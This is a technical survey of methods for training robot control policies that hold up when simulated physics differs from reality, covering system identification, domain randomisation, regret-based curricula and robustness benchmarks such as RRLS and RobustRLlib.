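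A fitted parameter can also compensate for an effect the simulator leaves out. Suppose a 10 kg robot's motors deliver only 80% of the commanded force during hard accelerations, but the simulator assumes they always deliver all of it. The robot then accelerates as if it weighed 12.5 kg, so a fit to those accelerations gives that mass. This makes the simulator more accurate for similar motions but less accurate for gentle ones, where the motors deliver the full force.

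### When the distribution becomes too narrow

Keeping some width in the distribution protects against such errors, but Bayesian updates can remove it quickly. EPOpt's likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, as though their errors were independent. Suppose one step estimates the mass with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so after 1,000 steps it is about 0.03. If an unmodelled effect shifts the best fit by 0.5, the true mass is then about 16 standard deviations from the centre of the distribution.

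Training on that distribution is almost the same as training at a single wrong mass, which produced the brittle hoppers at the start of this report. CVaR does not help here because it can only give more weight to settings that the source distribution still includes. BayesSim's cart-pole policies showed a milder form of the problem. They did better than policies trained with uniform sampling, particularly at the true parameters, but performed poorly when the pole was much heavier than in training.

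A wide distribution also has drawbacks, as SimOpt's drawer test showed. A reasonable compromise, used in recent work on legged robots, is to centre the distribution on the fitted values but keep a moderate range around them.

### Choosing which motions to record

If ordinary motion cannot separate the parameters, the robot has to move differently. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, present a two-stage method called SPI-Active:

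1. Record the robot performing hand-designed motions and running existing policies. Replay the recorded control inputs in many simulators at once, and search for the parameters that best reproduce the motion.
2. Use these parameters to plan more informative motions, record them on the robot and repeat the fit.

The planning in stage 2 relies on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predicted motion is to each parameter. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the information matrix is approximately

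$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_t J_t^\top J_t,$$

where $J_t$ contains the change in the predicted next state per unit change in each parameter. The inverse $F^{-1}$ sets a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so the planner minimises its trace, the sum of these bounds over the parameters. It changes only the commands to an existing walking policy, such as speed, gait and body tilt, because a policy trained purely to gather information could move erratically. A penalty also discourages commands that make the robot fall.

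They tested the method on a four-legged Go2 robot carrying a 4.7 kg payload, and used stage 1 alone on a G1 humanoid. The table gives errors on the physical robots relative to a baseline simulator with moderate randomisation, which included the Go2's payload.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Speed tracking | Tilt tracking | Humanoid speed tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
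| Wider randomisation | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Fit after stage 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Fit after stage 2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | not tested |

Widening the ranges made four of the five tasks worse. The fitted versions kept the baseline's moderate ranges, varying the mass of the robot's body by up to 20% either way. Stage 2 lowered the error further on all four Go2 tasks, most of all on the turning jump. On tilt tracking, stage 1 barely helped, probably because its motions did not tilt the body enough, and most of the improvement came in stage 2. More data alone does not explain the gain, since random commands in stage 2 gave a larger error on the forward jump than planned ones did.

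Some of the fitted parameters were clearly wrong. The estimated mass rose by only 2.44 kg for the 4.7 kg payload, while the body's resistance to rolling rose about sixteenfold, far more than the payload could explain. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect overfitting, or too little information in the motions to tell the parameters apart. Even so, the fitted simulator produced better policies than the baseline, which included the payload.

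A likely reason is that the fitted simulator also modelled how the motors lose torque under heavy load. In a separate comparison of motor models, including this torque loss cut the forward-jump error by 45% relative to assuming perfect motors. The improvement may therefore come more from adding this missing effect than from finding better masses.

Shin and colleagues argue that minimising the trace of $F^{-1}$ can reward vigorous motion too much. In their simple model, doubling every input and velocity cuts the trace to a quarter, though the two parameter estimates remain just as correlated. Larger motions would improve the estimates if random noise were the only source of error, but they help much less when the error comes from an unmodelled effect that grows with the motion.

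Their method therefore scores each parameter by the information that remains after accounting for all the others. For $\theta$ in the simple model, this is

$$S_\theta = F_{\theta\theta} - \frac{F_{\theta\phi}^2}{F_{\phi\phi}}.$$

When the velocity is always half the input, $S_\theta$ is zero, however hard the robot moves. If the robot spends half its time braking as described earlier, $F_{\theta\phi}$ is zero and $S_\theta$ equals $F_{\theta\theta}$. The method divides $S_\theta$ by a power of $F_{\theta\theta}$ to reduce the reward for simply moving harder. It also splits the motion into segments and scores each parameter on its best segment, so no single movement has to distinguish all the parameters.

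Shin and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of four systems, including the Go2 and the G1, where its parameter errors were 39.6% lower on average than those of the strongest earlier method for choosing motions. They also tested it on a physical K1 humanoid, where the fitted simulator predicted the robot's motion more accurately. This is weaker evidence than a low parameter error, because wrong parameters can also predict motion well.

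### Learning a correction to the simulator

Some effects have no parameter to fit. A network can learn to correct for them instead. *ASAP* (2025) replays a humanoid's recorded actions in the simulator, where the motion drifts away from the real one. It then trains a correction $\Delta a_t$ to the actions that brings the two together:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,\, a_t + \Delta a_t).$$

The simulator's own physics stays unchanged. *Contact-UAN* (2026) similarly adjusts the target positions sent to a humanoid's joints. To avoid overfitting, its network takes as input only how well each joint follows its commands, and joints with identical motors share weights.

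*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* considers corrections to both the joint targets and the torques. The torque correction runs 1,000 times a second, faster than the policy chooses actions, so it can represent quicker effects. Its network has hidden layers of only 8 and 4 units and uses the three most recent joint positions and velocities.

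These corrections can represent effects that no choice of body mass would reproduce, such as friction inside a motor or delays in its response. But they are harder to interpret than physical parameters, and Sobanbabu and colleagues warn that they may overfit the recorded tasks. For example, a correction learned from walking may be inaccurate for jumping, because recordings of walking contain little data on how the motors behave in a jump.

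*World Translation* (2026) identifies another limit of correcting the simulator's inputs or outputs. Both approaches assume the robot's recent observations reveal the hidden causes of the error. If a dry floor and a wet one produce the same readings until a foot slips, the network cannot predict the slip from those readings, however many real trials it trains on.

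## Letting the policy's progress choose the settings (2019–2025)

An engineer who has run no trials on the real system has to guess how far its mass, friction and motor strength might differ from the simulator's values. The guessed range may be too narrow to include the real values, or so wide that it includes settings no policy can solve. From 2019, several groups used the policy's results in simulation to choose which settings to train on.

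The policy gradient shows why those results are a useful guide. If the policy succeeds in every run of an easy setting, the returns all match a well-fitted baseline, and the trajectories get weights of about zero in the gradient. The same happens in an unsolvable setting, where every run fails. Uniform sampling draws trajectories from both kinds of setting. Training on the worst settings avoids the easy ones but favors the unsolvable ones. If a tenth of the settings are unsolvable and give the lowest returns, EPOpt at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ trains almost entirely on them. Active Domain Randomization failed in this way when its range included engines too weak for a landing.

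### Widening each range from its edges

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Their method, Automatic Domain Randomization, gives each parameter a range and adjusts the two ends separately:

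1. Start with every range closed to a single value, calibrated on the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at one end of its range. Draw the others from their current ranges, run the policy and record how many moves it completes.
3. After enough runs at that end, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.
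4. Between these tests, train on settings drawn from the whole of the current ranges.

The table shows the results on the real hand, with ten trials per row. A full scramble takes 43 moves (26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube), and performing one is as hard as solving the cube. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, except in the last row, where the policy used only cameras.

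| Training ranges | Mean moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full scramble in two of its ten trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Besides having different ranges, the two policies trained for months used more computing power, and Akkaya and colleagues changed the network and the simulator along the way. Only the first two rows can be compared directly, and the gain between them was two moves.

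A simpler task, turning a block to a series of given orientations, gives stronger evidence. Two policies with the same network were trained for about 14 days, one on hand-set ranges and the other on automatic ones. In simulation, tested on the hand-set ranges, the hand-set policy reached 42.5 orientations in a row out of a possible 50, and the automatic policy reached 40.5. On the real hand, the hand-set policy reached 2.7 and the automatic policy 13.3. The hand-set ranges came from an earlier project, whose policy had managed 18.8 on the real hand. By 2019 the hardware and the simulator had changed, and that same policy managed only 4.0, so ranges tuned to one machine can evidently go out of date.

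Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening mattered, or only the final ranges. They took the ranges from four stages of an automatic run and trained new policies from scratch on each. The automatic run improved much faster than all four, and training was slower with wider fixed ranges.

All these policies had an LSTM memory, which probably explains how one policy could work across such wide ranges. In simulated trials, the average time for a cube flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the first few flips, then rose sharply when Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory. A small network given the memory as input also predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, although the policy had not been explicitly trained to record the cube's size.

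The whole project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, partly because each test at the edge of a range helps set only one end of that range. With 17 varied parameters there are 34 ends, so if each decision took 50 runs (an invented figure), moving every end once would take 1,700 runs. The ranges also form a box, so excluding one bad corner, such as a heavy body with weak motors, requires narrowing a whole range.

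### Widening the distribution without extra tests

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, remove the separate tests. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the source distribution $P$ with the highest entropy $\mathcal{H}(P)$, a measure of how widely it spreads its draws, at which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathcal{H}(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success} \mid P) \ge c.$$

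The engineer defines success, such as a return above some threshold or a box within 3 cm of its goal. Each update can move $P$ only a limited distance, measured by KL divergence, because large jumps would make training unstable.

DORAEMON estimates the success rate under a candidate distribution by reweighting the trajectories it has already collected for training. Suppose 20% of these came from light robots, 60% from medium ones and 20% from heavy ones, with success rates of 50%, 90% and 30%. The overall rate is 70%. If the new distribution drew a third from each group, the estimated rate would be about 57%. With $c = 0.5$ the method may widen the distribution that far, but with $c = 0.6$ it has to stop earlier. The estimate can be too high, so the actual success rate may fall below $c$. When it does, the method first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated rate.

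Tiboni and colleagues used $c = 0.5$ throughout. If a policy solves every solvable setting, $P$ can then keep widening until half of the draws are unsolvable. In a small test, a cart had to hold its position on a slope of unknown steepness. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, for example, no policy can hold the cart on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Lower values of $c$ let the distribution spread further into slopes where no policy could succeed, but the policy learned to handle all the feasible slopes at every value they tried.

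On six MuJoCo tasks with varied masses, sizes and frictions, DORAEMON succeeded over more of the full range of settings than Automatic Domain Randomization. On two of the tasks, Walker2D and a swimming robot, performance declined later in training, probably because of the harder or impossible settings, so Tiboni and colleagues kept the best earlier policy.

Their test on a physical arm had 17 uncertain parameters. The arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. In the next table, LSDR is an earlier method that fits a normal distribution of training settings to raise the average return over a fixed range.

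| Training settings | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| One central setting | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Uniform over the full range | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| Automatic Domain Randomization | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60% |

Uniform sampling over the full range did worse than no variation, and none of the ten policies trained that way learned anything useful. The simulated results are based on 10,000 trajectories, but each method had only 30 trials on the real arm, so DORAEMON's lead over LSDR there (18 successes to 14) could easily be due to chance.

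DORAEMON as tested still treats the parameters as independent, each with a single-peaked or similarly simple distribution. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, replace these with a normalizing flow, a network that bends a simple distribution into almost any shape. It can put weight on two separate regions, or on heavy robots only when their friction is also high. Their method, GOFLOW, maximises

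$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[\eta(\pi, p)\right] + a\,\mathcal{H}(P) - b\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P\right),$$

where $a$ rewards variety and $b$ slows down changes. The first term pulls $P$ towards settings where the policy does well. To keep the flow from collapsing onto a few of them, GOFLOW also runs the policy in settings drawn uniformly from the full range, as many in each round as it draws for training. It therefore gives up the saving that DORAEMON gained by reusing its training runs.

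Curtis and colleagues deliberately chose very wide ranges, including 0 to 200 kg for the body mass of a four-legged robot. They measured coverage, the share of the full range in which the policy's return exceeds a threshold. The table shows both coverage and the mean return over the worst tenth of outcomes.

| Task | Coverage: GOFLOW | Coverage: uniform | Worst tenth: GOFLOW | Worst tenth: uniform |
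|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 13.8% | 6.0% | −821 | −920 |
| Ant | 5.6% | 1.4% | 198 | 362 |
| Quadcopter | 1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Four-legged robot | 27.5% | 1.2% | −2.8 | 0.1 |
| Humanoid | 27.4% | 19.5% | 377 | 657 |
| Gear insertion | 3.5% | 0.0% | 14.2 | 8.6 |

GOFLOW had the highest average coverage on all six tasks, in a comparison that included LSDR, DORAEMON and Automatic Domain Randomization. But uniform sampling did better than GOFLOW in the worst tenth of cases on three tasks. This is not surprising, because a sampler that favours solvable settings gives the policy less practice in hard ones. With coverage below 30%, the worst tenth also consists entirely of failures, so the comparison there only measures how badly each method fails.

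The wide ranges put the older methods at a disadvantage. Some of these tasks are unsolvable at the middle of the range, so a method that starts there and widens outwards cannot make initial progress. Akkaya and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from the real robot's calibrated values.

In gear-insertion trials on a real robot arm, GOFLOW succeeded 9 times out of 10, uniform sampling 6 times, and the three other adaptive methods 5 times each. If GOFLOW and uniform sampling were equally good, GOFLOW would still lead by at least this much about 15% of the time.

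### Why an unsolvable setting has no regret

Range widening needs a threshold for success, and one threshold may not suit every setting. Heavy robots may be unable to reach a return that light ones reach easily. Regret compares the policy with what is possible in each setting:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, p) = \max_{\pi'} \eta(\pi', p) - \eta(\pi, p).$$

An invented example with three engine strengths for a lander shows the difference.

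| Engine | Best attainable return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to land | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Weak | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Strong | 250 | 240 | 10 |

A sampler that looks for the lowest return picks the first engine, where training cannot help, while one that looks for the highest regret picks the second. The same difference affects the final choice of policy. As long as the first engine is in the permitted set, no policy can have a worst-case return above −100. The worst-case objective therefore gives the same score to a policy that lands safely with the weak engine and to one that always gets 50 there, even though their largest regrets differ.

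Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, made this argument about mazes, where a generator that minimises the policy's reward walls off the goal. They proved that minimising the largest regret instead produces a policy that succeeds in every solvable setting, provided two conditions hold. First, every return must count clearly as a success or a failure, with a gap between the two groups wider than the spread within either. Second, a policy that succeeds in every solvable setting must exist. Hopper's returns vary continuously with speed, so they do not obviously meet the first condition.

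### Estimating regret

A method called FARR finds the best attainable return for each setting it scores by training a separate policy for that setting. One hopper policy needs at least 20,000 trajectories, so scoring ten settings would take at least 200,000. Methods that need fewer trajectories use a substitute for the best return.

In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues train the policy they want to use, the protagonist, alongside a second policy, the antagonist. A third network, the generator, chooses the settings. Both policies run several times in each setting, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist both train to increase this estimate. If the goal is unreachable, both policies fail and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest in settings that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

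The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the antagonist performs. If the antagonist's best return with the weak engine above is 150, the estimated regret is 100 instead of 150. If it gets 50, like the protagonist, the estimate is zero and the setting looks unsolvable. PAIRED also has to simulate and train two policies to produce one. In Dennis and colleagues' tests, its policies did better in unfamiliar environments than policies trained with uniform sampling or worst-case generators.

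Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel took a simpler route in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). (This literature calls a setting a level, as in a video game.) Their method generates settings at random, stores those with the highest scores and returns to them later. The replay probability mixes two distributions,

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}} + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}},$$

where the second favours settings that the policy has not visited for a while, since their scores describe an older policy. The score comes from trajectories already collected. It measures how wrong the value network was, meaning the network that predicts the return from each state. Large errors suggest that there is still something to learn.

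*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) brought this method closer to regret. Its robust version updates the policy only on replayed settings and uses random ones purely for scoring, which doubles the simulation but allows a proof. If training settles at a point where neither the policy nor the choice of settings can gain by changing alone, the policy minimises the largest regret. The proof concerns true regret, whereas the method uses one of two scores:

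- Positive value loss averages how far the trajectory turned out better than the value network predicted, counting only the steps where it did.
- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return $R_{\max}$ the policy has ever achieved in the setting, and subtracts the value network's prediction $V(s_t)$ averaged over the trajectory.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds small random edits to stored settings. It takes a setting with a high score, edits it, scores the result and keeps it if the score is high enough. This method needs little compute to find settings near the limit of what the policy can do, because a small change to a setting that is slightly too hard often produces another that is also slightly too hard.

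### What the regret estimates actually measured

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked these scores on a simulated wheeled robot that uses a laser distance sensor to drive around walls to a goal. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with the robot's actual results. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas a regret estimate should fall. Positive value loss was weakly linked to layouts the robot solved only sometimes, but it varied so much that solved layouts often scored highly too.

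They suspect the value network is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well. Poor predictions can reverse the ranking. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the network predicts 0.7 for every layout because it cannot distinguish them. A layout the robot has mastered has $R_{\max} = 1$ and scores 0.3, although its regret is 0. A solvable layout that the robot has never solved has $R_{\max} = 0$ and scores −0.7, although its regret is 1.

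Rutherford and colleagues propose a score that needs no value network. Write $p$ from here on for the policy's success rate in one setting, rather than for the setting itself. The score, called learnability, is $p(1-p)$:

- At $p = 0$ it is $0 \times 1 = 0$.
- At $p = 0.5$ it is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the maximum.
- At $p = 1$ it is $1 \times 0 = 0$.

They read $p$ as the chance of a successful run to learn from and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. The policy gradient leads to the same formula. With a reward of 1 for success and a baseline of $p$, a successful run has weight $1-p$ and a failed one has weight $-p$. The mean squared weight is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, so learnability is largest where the mean squared weight of the trajectories in the update is largest.

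Their method, Sampling For Learnability, tests the policy on thousands of random settings and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$. It trains the policy on these for a number of updates, then tests again. The next table shows what each method had stored for training, averaged over all of training.

| Stored layouts | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized Level Replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
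| Prioritized Level Replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Random layouts | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sampling For Learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The regret-based methods had stored layouts that were easier than random ones. To compare the finished policies, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable layouts, found those where each policy did worst, and reran the policy on them so that bad luck in the first runs would not count. Average success was similar for every method, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst layouts. It also did best on the worst levels of Minigrid, a grid maze, although most methods scored about equally on hand-designed tests there.

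In a control experiment that directly tested the case for regret, Rutherford and colleagues replaced learnability with $1-p$ and allowed only solvable layouts, which makes the score close to true regret. This version matched Sampling For Learnability. The same score did badly when they included unsolvable layouts, because it kept selecting them. Regret itself was a good guide in these tests, unlike the usual estimates of it.

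Selecting layouts takes a lot of simulation, roughly 60% of all steps for the wheeled robot. Each round tested 5,000 layouts for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps. The 50 policy updates that followed each used 256 parallel runs of 512 steps, about 6.6 million steps in total. Rutherford and colleagues ran everything on graphics processors, where the tests took less time than the updates, and they gave their method fewer updates so that its total computing time matched ACCEL's. On a slow simulator, the tests would take up a much larger share of the computing time.

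### Replies and newer scores

Learnability cannot distinguish an impossible setting from a solvable one that the policy has not solved yet, since both have $p = 0$. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that difficult but feasible parameters therefore receive no training. Estimating $p$ from only a few runs makes the problem worse, because a setting with a true success rate of 5% shows no success in four runs about 81% of the time. The policy may still learn to solve such settings by improving on slightly easier neighbours, but only if there are neighbours of intermediate difficulty.

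Chance can cause the opposite error, making the score too high. If a random gust knocks a robot over in half of all runs, whatever the robot does, then $p(1-p) = 0.25$, although there is nothing to learn and the regret is zero. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. For continuous returns, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated runs, which would have the same weakness.

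*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects its training levels using $p(1-p)$, citing the poor record of the two regret scores. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) instead try to estimate regret more accurately.

### Physics and layouts

The evidence for range widening comes from experiments that varied physical parameters. Akkaya and colleagues varied sizes, masses, friction, gravity and delays, and Tiboni and colleagues varied masses, friction and damping. Curtis and colleagues also varied physical parameters on five robots, but in the gear task they varied how the gripper held the gear.

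The evidence on regret comes mostly from mazes, room layouts and terrain. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), for example, compares PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL on racing tracks, mazes with up to 60 blocks, and a two-legged walker. Random mazes often have no route to the goal, so ignoring unsolvable settings helps a great deal there. On EPOpt's hopper, one policy worked for nearly every mass, so a sampler that favored low returns had few impossible settings to get stuck on.

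A memoryless policy can detect a maze's walls but not physical parameters such as friction, so some of its regret may be impossible to remove. The best memoryless policy has a regret of 40 on each of the slippery and rough tables from earlier. A sampler that follows regret would keep returning to these tables even though more training on them would not help. Rutherford and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Beukman and others that training on true regret can stagnate for this kind of reason. Giving the policy memory removes most of the problem, cutting the regret on each table to 4.

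## How robustness is tested, and what benchmarks found (2024–2026)

Most of the experiments described so far use a similar protocol. Researchers train a policy on one range of settings, freeze it, and run it several times in each of many test settings. The test settings form either a grid over the range or a random sample from it. Researchers then report the mean return and a measure of the tail, such as CVaR or the lowest return in any setting.

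### How little data the tail contains

With 100 test settings and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the usual estimate of CVaR is an average of only ten numbers. For a random sample of $N$ settings, the standard error of this estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\varepsilon)(q_\varepsilon - \text{CVaR}_\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon N}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of returns within the worst fraction and $q_\varepsilon$ is the cut-off return. Suppose the returns in the worst tenth spread evenly from 1,000 to 2,000, so the true CVaR is 1,500. With 100 settings the standard error is about 176, and halving it takes 400 settings. Treating the ten lowest returns as an ordinary sample gives only 91, because that calculation ignores the error in the cut-off. Testing two policies on the same settings makes the comparison more precise, since an unusually hard sample tends to lower both scores.

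The lowest return is even harder to estimate. If a policy fails in a region that has a 1% chance of being sampled on each draw, a random sample of 100 settings misses the region 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, the sample misses it 90% of the time. Sampling the region at least once with 95% probability takes about 300 draws in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

A grid that includes the ends of each parameter's range always covers the corners, such as the heaviest body with the weakest motors, where failures are often likely. But it can miss a narrow region of poor performance between grid points, and each added parameter multiplies the number of points to test.

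Noise in the returns causes the opposite error, making the worst setting look worse than it is. Suppose a policy's true return is 3,000 in all 1,000 settings of a grid, returns from single runs have a standard deviation of 300, and each setting gets five runs. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will be around 2,565. Running the policy again in the settings that looked worst, as Rutherford and colleagues did, corrects this.

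The number of training runs matters more than the number of test runs for a claim about an algorithm. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 500 points, and each of two algorithms has five runs, their average scores must differ by more than 700 points for the difference to be statistically significant under a standard test.

### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) standardised the test settings for six MuJoCo tasks. It varies one to three masses or frictions per task, mostly over the ranges Tanabe and colleagues used for M2TD3, and supplies a fixed grid for testing. It also offers a version with external forces, as in RARL.

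They compared five methods, all built on the TD3 algorithm, on the five tasks that have three varied parameters. They trained each method ten times per task, each time for 5 million steps, or 5,000 full-length trajectories. They trained plain TD3 only at the default parameters. NR-MDP, the only method not yet described here, mixes an opponent's action into the policy's own. The scores below are averages over the tasks, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

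| Method | Worst case | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3, default parameters | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Plain domain randomisation had the best mean performance on every task, and M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance on every task except Half-Cheetah. In the worst case, RARL did better than domain randomisation on Ant and on a task where a humanoid stands up, but worse on the other three. RARL's mean performance was lower than that of a policy trained without any variation.

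The unscaled returns show how firmly the ten training runs support the ranking. The numbers after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Task | Worst case: domain randomisation | Worst case: M2TD3 | Mean: domain randomisation | Mean: M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 ± 395 | 2,323 ± 649 | 7,501 ± 143 | 5,577 ± 317 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,211 ± 916 | 2,032 ± 410 | 6,170 ± 443 | 4,001 ± 315 |
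| Hopper | 245 ± 167 | 274 ± 132 | 1,688 ± 226 | 1,193 ± 255 |
| Humanoid standing up | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 110,940 ± 22,396 | 109,598 ± 12,992 |
| Walker | 1,318 ± 778 | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 4,611 ± 463 | 4,311 ± 878 |

M2TD3 has a clear advantage in worst-case performance only on Ant. On Walker, its advantage falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the other differences are well within the noise. Domain randomisation has a clear advantage in mean performance on Ant, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. These results broadly agree with those of Tanabe and colleagues, whose code Zouitine and colleagues used for M2TD3.

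The scaled scores don't show some of this uncertainty. On the humanoid task, the worst-case scores of M2TD3 and TD3 differ by about 7,300 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference. This difference sets one unit on the scale, so a unit on this task is mostly noise, but the task still counts for a fifth of each method's average.

Hopper's test range also puts plain TD3 at a disadvantage. TD3 trained only at the default torso mass of 3.53, but the test grid covers 0.1 to 3.0, so it never trained on any of the tested masses. Neither domain randomisation nor M2TD3 solved the hardest Hopper settings, where worst-case returns were below 300, compared with mean returns above 1,000.

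Worst-case training did not help on Half-Cheetah. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes, so caution helps little.

They also tested NR-MDP and RARL policies against their opponents from training. On Half-Cheetah, NR-MDP scored about 10,990 against its own opponent, but its mean over changed masses and frictions was only 1,389, and its worst case was −819. A policy can evidently resist one kind of disturbance well and still fail when the physics changes.

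### Other kinds of shift

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader suite, with more than 60 tasks that include robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and teams of agents. It can disturb what the policy observes, the action it sends, and the environment itself. The disturbances may be random noise, deliberate attacks, or changes to the robot's body or surroundings, and they can occur at every step or only occasionally.

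The suite tests robustness in two ways. Applying a disturbance during both training and testing shows whether an algorithm can learn under it, while applying it only after training shows whether a trained policy can handle a disturbance it hasn't seen. Random noise on Half-Cheetah's observations or actions reduced PPO's performance in both tests, and performance fell faster when PPO had trained without the noise.

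Gu and colleagues compared small groups of algorithms on a few tasks each, so their results give no overall ranking, and they did not include plain domain randomisation. In two robot-arm tasks, they changed pairs of features together, such as a door's distance and the height of its handle. RSC, which trains on altered copies of its experience to break such misleading links, held up better than two other robust methods. The performance of OMPO, which is designed for changing physics, still declined significantly when Ant's gravity and wind or Hopper's body shape kept changing. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes both suites as young, with limited adoption.

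Part of the robust group's lead in RobustRLlib, the 2026 benchmark from the start of this report, comes from the underlying learning algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with the standard algorithm it builds on, when one was available. They trained each method five times and calculated 95% intervals from the variation between runs.

| Type of method | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
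|---|---|---|
| Online, trains in altered environments (RARL, domain randomisation) | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, alters the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, trains on futures from a learned model | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

Online methods collect new trajectories as they train, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset. The last type has the largest lead over the standard group, but most of that lead disappears in the matched comparison.

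No method did best under every kind of shift. Among online methods on Hopper, domain randomisation did best under changed physics and delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that corrupts the policy's observations, did best under corrupted observations and altered actions. Some of ATLA-SA's success may come from its longer training (about 5 million steps, compared with 1 million for domain randomisation) and from its policy having a memory.

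Several shifts at once hurt performance more than any one of them alone. Chen and colleagues combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delays of 8 to 16 milliseconds on Hopper, and used a similar mixture on a pushing task. The best online and offline policies both fell below half their normal scores.

RobustRLlib does not include M2TD3 or EPOpt, so it cannot show whether domain randomisation beats training on the worst settings. The only direct comparison of the two approaches in these three benchmarks is M2TD3 against domain randomisation on five tasks.

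### Inside the range, outside it and on hardware

Domain randomisation did well in both RRLS and RobustRLlib, but only RobustRLlib tested it outside its training range. In RRLS, agents trained on the full range of the test grid, so the result applies to settings the engineer has already listed. In RobustRLlib's three walking and running tasks, training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by at most 10%, while the tests changed them by 10% to 40%. Three quarters of those tests therefore lay outside the training range, and they show how gently performance declines when the engineer has chosen too narrow a range.

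A separate RobustRLlib experiment on the G1 humanoid distinguishes the two cases. Of its 31 test conditions, 2 are standard, 6 lie inside the range used for randomised training, 18 lie on its edge and 5 lie beyond it. In one of the tests beyond the range, actions took effect after 80 milliseconds, while training used delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds. An average over all 31 conditions would mostly reflect behaviour at the edge of the training range.

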